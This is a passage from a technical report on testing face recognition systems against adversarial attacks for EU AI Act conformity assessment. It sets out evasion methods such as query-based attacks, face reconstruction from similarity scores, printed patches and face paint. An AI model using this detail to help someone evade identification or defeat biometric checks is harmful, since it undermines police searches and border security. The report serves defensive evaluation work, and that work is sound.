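Correlation also isn't enough to set a pass mark. If every network scored 20 percentage points higher on the stored images than under PGD, the correlation would still be perfect. For lighting changes, RobFace ranked the networks correctly, but its scores were visibly different from the PGD scores. A laboratory could use such a set to rank products, but it would need a separate calibration to decide whether a product was robust enough.

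Testing with RobFace is much faster than attacking each network with PGD. For each kind of change, PGD took between 19 minutes and 3.8 hours per network on average, while RobFace took between 14 seconds and just under 3 minutes. Zhang and Sun put the speed-up at more than 200 times, though their average times imply a range from about 50 to 426 times, depending on the network. Building the set took nearly ten hours of computing for each kind of change, plus the time for the reference attacks, but a laboratory could reuse the set for every product it tests.

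### Does a secret seed prevent cheating?

A developer with a copy of the test images can train a network on them. Zhang and Sun therefore let the laboratory vary the selection. A number called the seed determines the random choice of images from which the genetic algorithm starts, and a different seed leads to a different final set. A laboratory could publish one set for practice and keep the seed for the official set secret.

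Retraining one network on the published set raised its score against glasses from 0 to 0.98, but it scored only 0.52 on a set made with a new seed. Changing the seed exposed much of the cheating, but the network still passed about half of the new images, after failing on every image before retraining.

Zhang and Sun attribute the remaining gain to real improvement, since training on attacked images is a form of adversarial training. They may be partly right, but both sets came from the same pool of candidates, made with the same photographs and surrogate, so the network may simply have learned to handle that pool. The code is public, so a developer could generate a similar pool and train on all of it without knowing the seed. A laboratory would do better to keep the photographs and surrogates secret along with the seed.

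### A competition with hidden test images

Tremoço and colleagues kept the test images hidden from developers in their 2025 competition. The Portuguese authentication company Youverse and a robotics institute at the University of Coimbra organised it. They released the training data in March and offered prizes of up to $3,500, according to Biometric Update's *IJCB's facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off* (2025). Ten teams requested the data, and the organisers selected the top five for publication.

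The training data contained images from ten attacks, with ArcFace as the surrogate:

- The Carlini–Wagner, L-BFGS and DeepFool attacks search for a small change that is enough to alter the decision.
- The basic and momentum iterative methods follow the gradient.
- DI²-FGSM and TI-FGSM add random resizing or smoothing to improve transfer.
- PI-FGSM concentrates the noise in patches.
- JSMA alters the most influential pixels.
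- An evolutionary attack searches without gradients.

The private test used good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. It had 11,000 clean pairs and 100,000 negative pairs, which show different people. The organisers made 44,000 dodging attacks with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two of them, the gradient methods SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. Of the other two methods, one lays a grid of black lines over the face, and the other alters the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible marks.

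The organisers describe the private attacks as unseen, but only three were new, because PI-FGSM was also on the training list. The grid and the altered bits aren't adversarial perturbations in the usual sense, because nobody computes them from a network's responses. They test whether a system can handle damaged images.

In the detection track, teams had to separate attacked images from clean ones:

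| Entry | Attacked images missed | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab-0 won with a small network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately and then added up the scores. It generalised well to the new attacks, but a surveillance system using it to check 100,000 ordinary faces a day would wrongly flag about 3,500. SaeidUCC's detector classified every image as clean, so it ranked first on false alarms while missing every attack, which is a good reason not to rank detectors on each error rate separately. A conformity test would also have to specify how to score an image that the system rejects.

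The grid was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's detector scored an image with a grid as more suspicious than a clean image only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The top detectors caught most of the other attacks almost perfectly.

In the resilience track, teams submitted recognition systems. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. It includes only the better of Gradient Ascent's two similar entries. The last row gives the equal error rate on clean images, measured at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are the same.

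| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Dodging, altered bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |
| Equal error rate, clean images | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |

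The organisers scored each entry by multiplying the share of attacks that failed by one minus the equal error rate under attack. Team-Roma won with 0.51, ahead of Gradient Ascent with 0.42 and SaeidUCC with 0.24. Team-Roma's system blurred each image slightly before passing it to a FaceNet model. Gradient Ascent used a large image-restoration network instead of a blur.

Team-Roma led partly because its network was more accurate to begin with. SaeidUCC used adversarial training and scored low, but that is poor evidence against the method. Its system had an error rate of 39% on clean images, and the two gradient-based dodging attacks each succeeded 41% of the time, which suggests that the perturbations did little extra harm. A laboratory should always test the unaltered photographs as well as the attacked ones, or it may mistake an inaccurate system for a vulnerable one.

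Training on an attack didn't guarantee resistance to it. PI-FGSM was in the training data and SI-FGSM wasn't, yet dodging with PI-FGSM succeeded more often against Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent. For Team-Roma, this may be because blurring removes SI-FGSM's fine-grained noise better than PI-FGSM's noise, which is concentrated in patches.

### What a fixed set offers a conformity test

A fixed set appeals to a regulator mainly because the test is repeatable. If two notified bodies give the same images to the same system at the same threshold, they should count the same errors. A provider could also run the set before and after an update and know that any difference came from the product.

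A fixed set also suits a notified body. The body can demand a model's parameters only as a last resort, so stored images are an obvious first test.

TALFW, RobFace and the resilience track all score pairs of images, while Article 15 applies to systems that search a gallery, so the laboratory would have to adapt them. To test dodging, it could enrol a clean photograph of each person and search with the attacked one. To test impersonation, it would have to include the targets in the gallery, since each attacked image imitates a particular face.

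### How a vulnerable system could pass

A high failure rate on stored attacked images, compared with the originals, proves that a system is vulnerable, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it is robust. Zhou and colleagues found that the basic attack computed on MobileFace fooled IR152 only 4.4% of the time. A test that allowed a 5% failure rate would have passed IR152, although a direct attack defeated it on every pair.

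The components around the network can have the same effect. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* reports tests in which the attacker and the target used the same ArcFace network but different face detectors. One dodging attack succeeded every time when both sides used the Dlib detector. When the target used the OpenCV detector, the same images succeeded 23% of the time. Images prepared with OpenCV succeeded 97% of the time against a system that used Dlib. A provider's system could therefore look secure because its detector crops faces differently from the laboratory's.

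A fixed set of attacked images also favors simple filters. Blurring did well on TALFW and won the resilience track, but an attacker who expects blurring can account for it when computing the perturbation. LowKey, the attack in the detector example, already computes each perturbation on both blurred and unblurred copies of the face.

A laboratory can reduce these problems by computing its images on several dissimilar surrogates, including adversarially trained ones, and by varying the detector and resizing method during the calculation. In the preprocessing study, such variation improved transfer by up to 27%. These measures can't remove the problems entirely, because a network unlike all the surrogates would still have an advantage, and a perturbation that has to work against every system is somewhat weaker against each one.

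### Keeping the images current and secret

A fixed set of attacked images becomes outdated as attacks improve. In one of Zhong and Deng's tests, a basic attack transferred 5% of the time, while their full method reached 64% with the same surrogate and budget. Kilany and Mahfouz describe more recent work that trains new surrogates and uses several saved intermediate versions of each in the attack. *Adv-TGD* (2026) introduces an attack that alters a face's internal representation in a text-guided image generator, and a set built from older pixel attacks contains no examples of this kind.

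Renewing the set is practical, at least with a method like RobFace, but it makes results harder to compare. A provider that fails this year's set may object that a competitor passed an easier one last year. The laboratory could run a few reference networks on both versions and adjust the pass mark for the difference in difficulty. This adjustment would be approximate, since a new set may be harder for some kinds of network and easier for others.

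To keep the test images secret, the laboratory should run the product on its own machines, because a provider that hosts the system itself receives every image during the first assessment. Scores can also give information away. A provider with unlimited resubmissions can try 20 versions of a network and keep the one that scores best, without ever seeing an image. Limiting resubmissions would help. Reporting only a pass or a fail would too, though an honest provider would then learn less about what to repair.

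The laboratory can check whether a set still works by attacking some systems directly, such as freely available networks and products whose providers agree to share their parameters. If direct attacks start to succeed much more often than expected from the results on the stored images, the set needs replacing.

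## What access and knowledge should the test give the attacker?

Every attack described so far assumes that the attacker can get altered pixels into the system and knows enough to choose them well. A test has to specify access and knowledge separately, because an attacker may have one without the other. Someone who posts a photograph online controls every pixel in it but may know nothing about the police's software, while an engineer at a camera company may know every parameter of the network but control only his own face.

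### Where an attacker can alter the image

Outsiders have the easiest access in retrospective police searches, because a suspect can alter a picture before posting it online. The website may compress the picture, but an attacker can prepare for both compression and alignment, and otherwise controls the pixels. That can be enough to defeat recognition almost completely. Jain and colleagues report that one generator of adversarial faces cut the share of same-person pairs that ArcFace accepted from 99.82% to 0.17%. A suspect has no such control when police search with footage from a shop's security camera, because the shop made the recording.

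In remote onboarding, a company checks a new customer over the internet using the customer's own camera, so the customer has access to the video stream behind it. Onboarding is usually verification, which Article 15 doesn't cover. With a border gate or street camera, an attacker has to get into the equipment or the network to reach the stream. In both cases the attacker controls the pixels, apart from changes made by video compression. But anyone who can replace the stream has simpler options than a perturbation, such as playing a video of the victim or of an empty street. Perturbations are useful mainly when a person also looks at the picture, or when other software would reject the simpler substitute.

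The enrolled photograph matters most at borders. Jain and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an adversarial image into the gallery, so that the system later matches his unaltered face to a known, harmless person. The image can keep causing errors until somebody replaces it.

How much control the attacker has over his enrolled photograph depends on how the authority enrols people. He has none if an office takes the photograph itself, most of it if he applies online, and something in between if the office scans a printed photograph. Police choose the pictures for their own watchlists, but if they have never arrested a suspect, they may have only pictures that he published himself.

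With live street cameras, the attacker can normally change only the scene in front of the lens and can't control exact pixel values. A pattern has to survive printing or painting, changes in light and distance, head movements and the camera's own processing before it reaches the alignment step. But the attacker can make much larger changes, since a pair of glasses can alter pixel values by far more than 8 levels out of 255.

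### What difference knowledge makes

An attacker with the network's full parameters might be an employee, or a customer who extracts the network from a camera. If the vendor built its product on a freely available network, the attacker could be anyone. Attackers without the parameters can still download a surrogate network.

The difference is especially large for accessories. In closed-set tests by Tong and colleagues, attacks using simulated eyeglass frames succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when the attacker knew both the training data and the architecture, but only 3% to 23% of the time when the attacker knew neither. Attacks using patterned face masks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time with knowledge of both and 26% to 30% with knowledge of neither.

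Many systems also return a similarity score, which tells an outsider a lot. To reconstruct a face from 100 scores, Kim and colleagues queried Amazon Rekognition with faces whose embeddings point in very different directions. Each score shows roughly how far the target's embedding y points in the direction of one of those faces:

sᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, y⟩ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding that the attacker's surrogate computes for the i-th face, and the angle brackets denote cosine similarity. The error εᵢ arises because Amazon's network and the surrogate don't match exactly. The attacker solves the 100 equations approximately for y, and another network turns the answer into a picture of a face.

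At Amazon's strict threshold of 99, this succeeded 92.8% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The earlier method the researchers had improved succeeded 0.33% of the time when they reran it with the same number of queries on the same version of Amazon's service. Most other score-based attacks need far more queries. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), for example, gives a figure of about 40,000 per image.

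The reconstructed faces don't look much like the targets, so a border guard who compared the pictures would probably notice the mismatch, but an unattended system would not have that check. Hiding the scores would stop outsiders from using this method, but Kim and colleagues point out that developers and other insiders may still see them.

### How far yes-or-no answers go

Some systems reveal only whether two faces match. An attacker then can't estimate a gradient in the usual way, because a tiny change to the image normally leaves the answer the same. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that instead starts with an image that already produces the wrong answer, such as random noise for dodging or the target's photograph for impersonation. The attack makes random changes that tend to bring the image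 closer to the attacker's original photograph, and keeps a change only if the image gets closer and the answer is still wrong. It also uses the successful changes to choose which parts of the image to change next.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) improved on this in *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*. They fit a 3D model to the face and restrict the changes to its surface, so the attack wastes no queries on the background. For dodging, they also reuse perturbations computed for similar-looking people.

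The table shows how large a change each attack still needed after a given number of queries to an ArcFace network. The figures are root-mean-square changes in colour levels, converted from the averages in the two papers.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, 2019 method | 13.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Dodging, 2019 method rerun in 2021 | 18.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 | not tested |
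| Dodging, 2021 method | 8.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | not tested |
| Impersonation, 2019 method | 12.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Impersonation, 2019 method rerun in 2021 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | not tested |
| Impersonation, 2021 method | 14.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 | not tested |

In RobFR, a white-box attacker needed a median change of 0.79 levels to dodge recognition by ArcFace. An attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers needs a change of about 1.0 levels after 100,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the copies of ArcFace and the thresholds differ, but keeping the parameters secret seems mainly to slow the attacker down.

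These results are for pairs of images. Dong and colleagues also attacked searches of a 500-person gallery, which is closer to what Article 15 covers. After 10,000 queries, impersonating a randomly chosen person in the gallery took a change of 2.4 levels and dodging took 1.9.

Their one commercial target, Tencent's service, was harder to attack. After 10,000 queries, impersonation still required an average change of about 12.9 levels, which is large enough to see, although they tried only ten pairs. Patch attacks also take many queries. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) allows 10,000 for dodging and 50,000 for impersonation.

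Whether an attacker can make that many queries depends on the deployment. Nobody can try a border gate 10,000 times, and a suspect normally can't query a police search tool at all. But if the vendor also sells the same network as an online service, the attacker can practise there. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* gives Face++'s basic commercial rate as about three queries per second, so 10,000 queries would take just under an hour, which is no obstacle to a criminal who needs only one picture. The 100 queries that Kim and colleagues used would take five minutes even at the 20 per minute that Microsoft's Azure Face allows for free.

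An operator could instead look for the stream of nearly identical images that these attacks produce. Byun and colleagues tested a detector that compares each query with recent ones. Across four attacks, it raised an average of between 166 and 192 alarms per photograph, out of a possible 200. When they added random noise to the background of most queries, the detector raised no alarms on any of the 100 test photographs, but the final perturbation was about three times as large. A test of such a detector should therefore tell the attacker that the detector is there.

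### What survives in front of a camera

Much of the work on physical attacks follows from the eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues designed in 2016. Software optimises the colours of the frames so that the wearer evades recognition or passes for someone else. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, credits Sharif's group with establishing this basic approach, which later researchers applied to stickers, makeup, masks and projected light. The survey reports that 3D adversarial meshes evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems in physical tests.

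A printed forehead patch is much simpler. The 2025 study that lists the query limits tested such a patch on ten people, who walked towards a camera while moving their heads slightly. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the comparison database. FaceNet, which the researchers hadn't used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

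Part of the effect on FaceNet probably comes from covering the forehead with something that looks like skin. In a digital test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a piece of another person's forehead fooled FaceNet 68% of the time, compared with 86% for the computed patch. On ArcFace, the rates were 6% and 81%, so the computed pattern clearly mattered there.

Frame-by-frame rates also exaggerate how well a person could hide from a watchlist camera, because the system has to identify them in only one frame. If the system misidentified someone in 70% of frames and the errors were independent, it would still identify them correctly in at least one of ten frames 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, but a test should record whether the system identifies the person at any point as they pass the camera.

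The most careful recent trial used face paint. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, computed patterns of stripes and chevrons that should work on any face, then painted them on 20 volunteers. They took 1,120 photographs from two distances and in five poses, with and without glasses for volunteers who wear them. The table shows how often the networks recognised two photographs as the same person. The last column is for images to which an image generator added the pattern.

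| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Computed pattern | Computed pattern, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% | 16.2% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 31.0% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% | 11.7% |
| TransFace, a vision transformer | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 49.7% |
| Mean of ten networks | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 26.2% |

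The generated images greatly overstated the danger. Using them also put some networks in the wrong order. IResNet100 did worst of these four on the generated images and best on real faces. The two tests used different people, and the real photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which explains some of the gap. Even so, a laboratory can't paint faces in software instead of running a trial with real people.

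The trial may also understate how well paint could prevent a match in other settings. Each person's photographs were all taken on the same day, so the unpainted pairs were easy to match. Several volunteers reported that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore a pattern, perhaps because phones use strict thresholds. A system that searches a large gallery also needs a strict threshold.

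Other physical attacks target the software that checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) lit printed portraits with coloured light. The light and tripod together cost less than $38. In the most successful laboratory arrangement, 88% of the photographs passed the anti-spoofing and quality checks and matched the right person. Two commercial anti-spoofing products accepted only 10.6% and 3.2%. But the team chose the colours and angles for the commercial test at random, so an attacker who chose them deliberately might do better.

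Success rates can be misleading when they come from a different task. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) mentions a patterned T-shirt that had a 57% success rate in physical tests against YOLOv2, a general object detector. That figure does not show whether a face recognition network would recognise the wearer.

### Do attackers like this exist?

Some security researchers think the attacker assumed in white-box tests hardly exists. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from the ATLAS catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Academics carried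 out some of them without malice. Others wouldn't have achieved a realistic criminal's goal, or ordinary security measures could have largely prevented them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, finds that attackers have other methods.

The documented fraud against face recognition fits this view. ATLAS includes a case from China in which two people hijacked a phone's camera feed to get past the face check of a government tax system, in a fraud worth about $77 million. They used prepared videos of other people's faces and did not need gradients. None of the studies discussed here documents a crime that used a computed perturbation to defeat face recognition.

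People in the industry also seem to worry more about visible attacks than about tiny pixel changes. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 of them, and 78% considered visible attacks more harmful, while 98% considered them easier to carry out. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. Still, more than half warned against underestimating small pixel changes. The survey is weak evidence, because the researchers recruited respondents through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and included their own coloured-light attack among the examples.

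Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually hide a person better than their paint. For a live street camera, this is a strong argument against prioritizing computed patterns, at least where masks are legal and don't attract attention.

This argument is much weaker for retrospective police search. Someone who wants to keep a social media profile can't cover his face in every picture, and he has no camera feed to hijack. A perturbation suits him well, and he doesn't need to understand gradients, because software can compute it for him. LowKey was made to protect social media users from face recognition in this way.

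The lack of known cases is also less reassuring for dodging than for fraud. A bank eventually discovers that money is missing, but when a police search fails to return a suspect, the officer will usually assume that the suspect isn't in the gallery.

The other argument for white-box tests is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A face network has no key that the operator can change after a leak, so repairing it may mean retraining the network and recomputing every enrolled embedding.

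Kim and colleagues provide good evidence that limits on an attacker's knowledge don't last. Before their work, an evaluator who allowed 100 queries at a threshold of 99 would have found Amazon's service almost perfectly secure against this kind of attack. A better attack then raised the success rate from 0.33% to 92.8%, although the service hadn't changed. A white-box test is less likely to go out of date because it doesn't depend on how hard it currently is for an attacker to get information about the system.

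In principle, a white-box test also sets an upper limit on what weaker attackers can do, because an attacker who knows the model's parameters can still use any method that doesn't require them. But the limit applies only to the kinds of change the test covers. Resistance to perturbations, for example, does not protect against an injected video of the right person.

A white-box test should also include attacks transferred from other networks and count whichever attack works best, because optimising on the tested network doesn't always find the strongest attack. In digital tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, chevron patterns optimised on one network sometimes lowered a second network's recognition rate more than patterns optimised on the second network itself. IResNet50 recognised 64% of people wearing a pattern optimised on IResNet50, but 53% of those wearing one optimised on TransFace.

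The sceptics have the stronger argument about remote onboarding and many live cameras, where the testing budget should go first to easier attacks. For uploaded and enrolled photographs, a conformity test should include white-box digital tests, because they simulate a plausible attacker who has slightly more information than usual.

### Grading the attacker

A specification can cover more than one attacker by scoring each attack by the effort it requires. The European scheme for injection attacks does this, and so does Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Common Criteria scores the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and opportunity to access it that an attack requires, and the total is the attack potential.

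For face recognition, three grades would probably be enough:

| Grade | Access | Knowledge | Time and expertise | Attacks to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Only what outsiders have in the intended use | Public information | One day, with published software | Perturbations computed on freely available networks |
| Enhanced | The same, plus a purchased copy or an online account | Scores or decisions, up to a stated number of queries | One month, one skilled engineer | Query attacks, and transfer attacks tuned to the product |
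| High | The same, plus the stream and the gallery | Full parameters and details of the defences | Several months, a team of specialists | White-box attacks, plus the best attacks from the lower grades |

The time limits are only suggestions. They describe the attacker, and the laboratory could work faster if the provider gave it the parameters and removed the query limits.

The intended use determines what the laboratory alters. For a retrospective search tool, it should alter digital photographs at every grade, because outsiders can already do that. For a street camera, the Basic and Enhanced tests should use patterns that a person can wear, with at least a small trial on real people. Direct changes to the pixels would belong in the High test, since only an insider or an intruder could make them. Tests of a border gate that searches a watchlist would also need wearable patterns, plus altered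 enrolment photographs if applicants can submit their own.

The specification should base the query limit on how many queries an attacker could make anywhere, including on other products that contain the same network. A limit of 100 queries would cover the attack on Amazon's service, and 10,000 would cover most of what attacks that use only yes-or-no answers can achieve. The Enhanced test can use decisions alone if neither the deployed system nor any other product with the same network reveals scores.

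Laboratories also need to separate the effort of developing an attack from the effort of repeating it, as smart-card evaluations under Common Criteria do. The forehead patch took 10,000 to 20,000 queries to design, but anyone with the file could now print and wear it, which would make it a Basic attack.

Under Article 15, solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the required grade could vary with the use. A system that searches for terrorism suspects should undergo the High test, because the people it looks for may have time, money and help from insiders. The laboratory should still report the results for the lower grades separately. Nearly all ordinary networks will do badly against a white-box attacker, and a police force choosing between two of them needs to know which one a suspect could defeat with downloaded software and little preparation.

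## Which changes to the image should the test allow, and how large?

An attacker who could change a digital image without limit could always fool the system by replacing one face with another. A test therefore has to set a budget, meaning a limit on the size of the change, and specify the norm used to measure it, the scale of the pixel values and the point in the system where the limit applies.

### What each norm permits on a face

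Let δ be the perturbation and n the number of values in the image, which is 37,632 for a 112 by 112 colour crop. Most research uses one of three measures:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖₀ = the number of values for which δᵢ ≠ 0

The maximum norm, or L-infinity, limits the change to each pixel value separately. If the limit is small, the attacker can alter the whole face but only slightly, so the result looks like faint grain. The L2 norm limits the total change, which the attacker can spread thinly or concentrate around the eyes.

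L0 counts the changed values and ignores how far they move. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double its L0 size. L0 suits attacks that use stickers or glasses. An L0 budget of 5% of the crop allows about 1,880 changed values, enough for a square of 25 by 25 pixels in any colours.

A maximum-norm budget of ε also limits the L2 size, to ε√n. For 8/255 on the 112 by 112 crop, with values from 0 to 1:

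8/255 × √37,632 ≈ 0.0314 × 194 ≈ 6.1

An L2 budget of 6.1 allows every perturbation that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and many others. For example, the attacker could use nearly all of the L2 budget to shift every colour value in a 7 by 7 pixel square by half the colour range.

### The same number on different images

The L2 equivalent of 8/255 depends on the image size and the value scale:

| Colour image | Number of values | L2 limit, values 0 to 1 | L2 limit, values −1 to 1 | L2 limit, values 0 to 255 |
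|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 443 |
| 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1,552 |
| 160 × 160 | 76,800 | 8.7 | 17.4 | 2,217 |
| 448 × 448 | 602,112 | 24.3 | 48.7 | 6,208 |

A maximum-norm budget depends on the scale of the pixel values, though not on the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 in one demonstration, which was about one colour level on their network's scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be nearly two levels.

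Even a careful reader can misjudge the size of a published perturbation. Deb and colleagues trained an image generator for dodging with an L2 setting of 3, on 160 by 160 crops with values from about −1 to 1. On that scale, 3 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 levels. But their formula for the final image adds the perturbation on a 0 to 1 scale, which makes the change about 2.8 levels. The setting also isn't a firm limit, because training only penalises changes above it.

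A specification can avoid most of this confusion by stating every budget in colour levels from 0 to 255 and dividing L2 sizes by √n, as Yang and colleagues did. A change of 8 levels everywhere then has an L2 size of 8, whatever the image's size.

### Where the budget applies

Suppose a face fills 448 by 448 pixels of a photograph that a suspect posts online. The system shrinks it to 112 by 112, so each pixel in the crop is roughly the average of a 4 by 4 block. If the attacker changes all 16 pixels in a block by 8 levels in the same direction, the matching pixel in the crop also changes by 8. If he raises or lowers each one by 8 levels at random, the changes mostly cancel, typically leaving a change of about 2. An attacker who plans for the shrinking can therefore keep the full effect, although the coarser pattern may be easier to see.

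For uploaded and enrolled pictures, the budget should apply to the photograph as submitted, because the attacker edits that photograph and an officer might look at it. A budget on the aligned crop is simpler to use and suits a worst-case test of the network alone. A budget on the network's input is a poor choice because networks differ in input size and pixel scale, so the same number would permit different changes in different products.

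The laboratory also has to specify what happens to the image after the attack, starting with rounding, because an ordinary image file stores whole colour levels. When Yang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack to impersonate people to the MobileFace network, the median change was only 0.49 levels in the scaled L2 norm. Rounding would erase any change of less than half a level to a colour value, so some of these attacks might fail once the image is saved. The laboratory should save the attacked image and reload it before measuring the change and the score.

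Reducing the number of colour levels before recognition gives little protection. When Yang and colleagues tried it, the Carlini–Wagner attack still needed a median change of only 0.78 levels to avoid recognition, which is within the range for undefended networks.

JPEG compression has a larger effect because it discards fine detail, where much of a typical perturbation lies. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often undid much of the damage from small gradient-sign perturbations of general photographs, but wasn't enough against larger ones.

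In *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran impersonation attacks on 1,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a nominal perturbation budget of 10 levels. They computed the perturbations on one network and tested them on another, MobileFace. Lower JPEG quality settings mean stronger compression.

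| Attack | Uncompressed | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 80.5% | 68.5% | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| Basic iterative method, smoothed | 83.2% | 78.2% | 71.3% | 56.1% |
| With random resizing (DI) | 96.1% | 94.6% | 92.4% | 84.3% |
| With random resizing, smoothed | 97.7% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 87.9% |

Moderate compression hardly affected the stronger attack. The smoothing method halves the image size, takes a gradient step and enlarges the image again, which removes fine detail from the perturbation. But the published algorithm has no step that returns values to within the budget, and repeated resizing blurs sharp edges, so some values may have changed by more than 10 levels. This is another reason to measure the change on the final image.

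The attacker may not know which compression quality a website uses. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022), an attack designed for quality 75 did worse on uncompressed images than on images compressed at that setting. A laboratory should therefore compute its attacks over a range of settings, unless the product always compresses images in the same way.

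Realignment can matter more than compression, although Parlayıcı and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare for it. A fair test measures the perturbation budget before any of this processing, counts successes after it, and uses an attack that takes the processing into account.

### Where 8/255 came from

The budget of 8/255 is a research convention. Goodfellow and colleagues first argued that a network shouldn't react to changes smaller than one level, because an 8-bit image discards anything finer. This would justify a budget of about one level, but they used much larger ones elsewhere, including a quarter of the full range, or about 64 levels, for handwritten digits. They reasoned that those images are almost pure black and white and that people can still read the altered digits.

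Mądry and colleagues then used a limit of 8 levels for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures of animals and vehicles. Their work became a standard reference for attacks and defences. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect what looks similar to people. They treated the maximum norm as a natural choice and left more comprehensive measures to future research.

Some face recognition studies, including RobFR and FACESEC, adopted this number, although a 112 by 112 face crop has about 12 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Other face studies use 10 or 16.

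*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined why 27 widely cited papers used norms. About half followed earlier papers, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

A convention makes results comparable, but a provider that failed a legal test at 8 levels could reasonably ask why the limit wasn't set at 6.

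### Other ways to justify a number

One option is to base the budget on the smallest change that defeats current systems. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ordinary networks typically failed below 2 levels and adversarially trained ones at around 10 or more, so a budget in between would separate the two groups. This approach helps a laboratory choose an informative test and fits the Act's reference to the state of the art. However, it doesn't establish what an attacker would do, since someone who needs 12 levels to escape a watchlist will use that many whatever the test's budget is.

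Sensor noise could set a lower limit on the size of the changes tested. A laboratory could photograph the same scene repeatedly and measure how much each pixel's value varies. A system that fails after a computed change no larger than this variation has very little margin. But the noise level can't set an upper limit, because an attacker might try larger changes.

The usual reason for limiting the size of a change is that people shouldn't notice it. This makes sense only if someone looks at the image and would act on what they see. An officer may look at a photograph before uploading it, and a clerk may check a passport application. Nobody normally inspects each frame from a street camera, so an attacker there has no reason to keep the change invisible. Even an officer who notices some grain in a photograph may assume it came from a cheap phone.

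### Do people notice?

The most direct evidence for faces comes from *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021), which tested four dodging attacks that use a system's outputs and have L2 budgets. Paid online workers saw an example with a very strong perturbation, then judged whether other faces had been altered. Eleven workers voted on each image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how often the majority vote was correct, where guessing would give about 50%.

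| Attack | Budget 12: success / people correct | Budget 16: success / people correct | Budget 20: success / people correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85% / 47% | 96% / 64% | 99.8% / 60% |
| Bandits | 89% / 42% | 98% / 60% | 99.8% / 54% |
| SimBA | 41% / 56% | 80% / 55% | 98% / 59% |
| Square | 86% / 71% | 96% / 95% | 99.8% / 97% |

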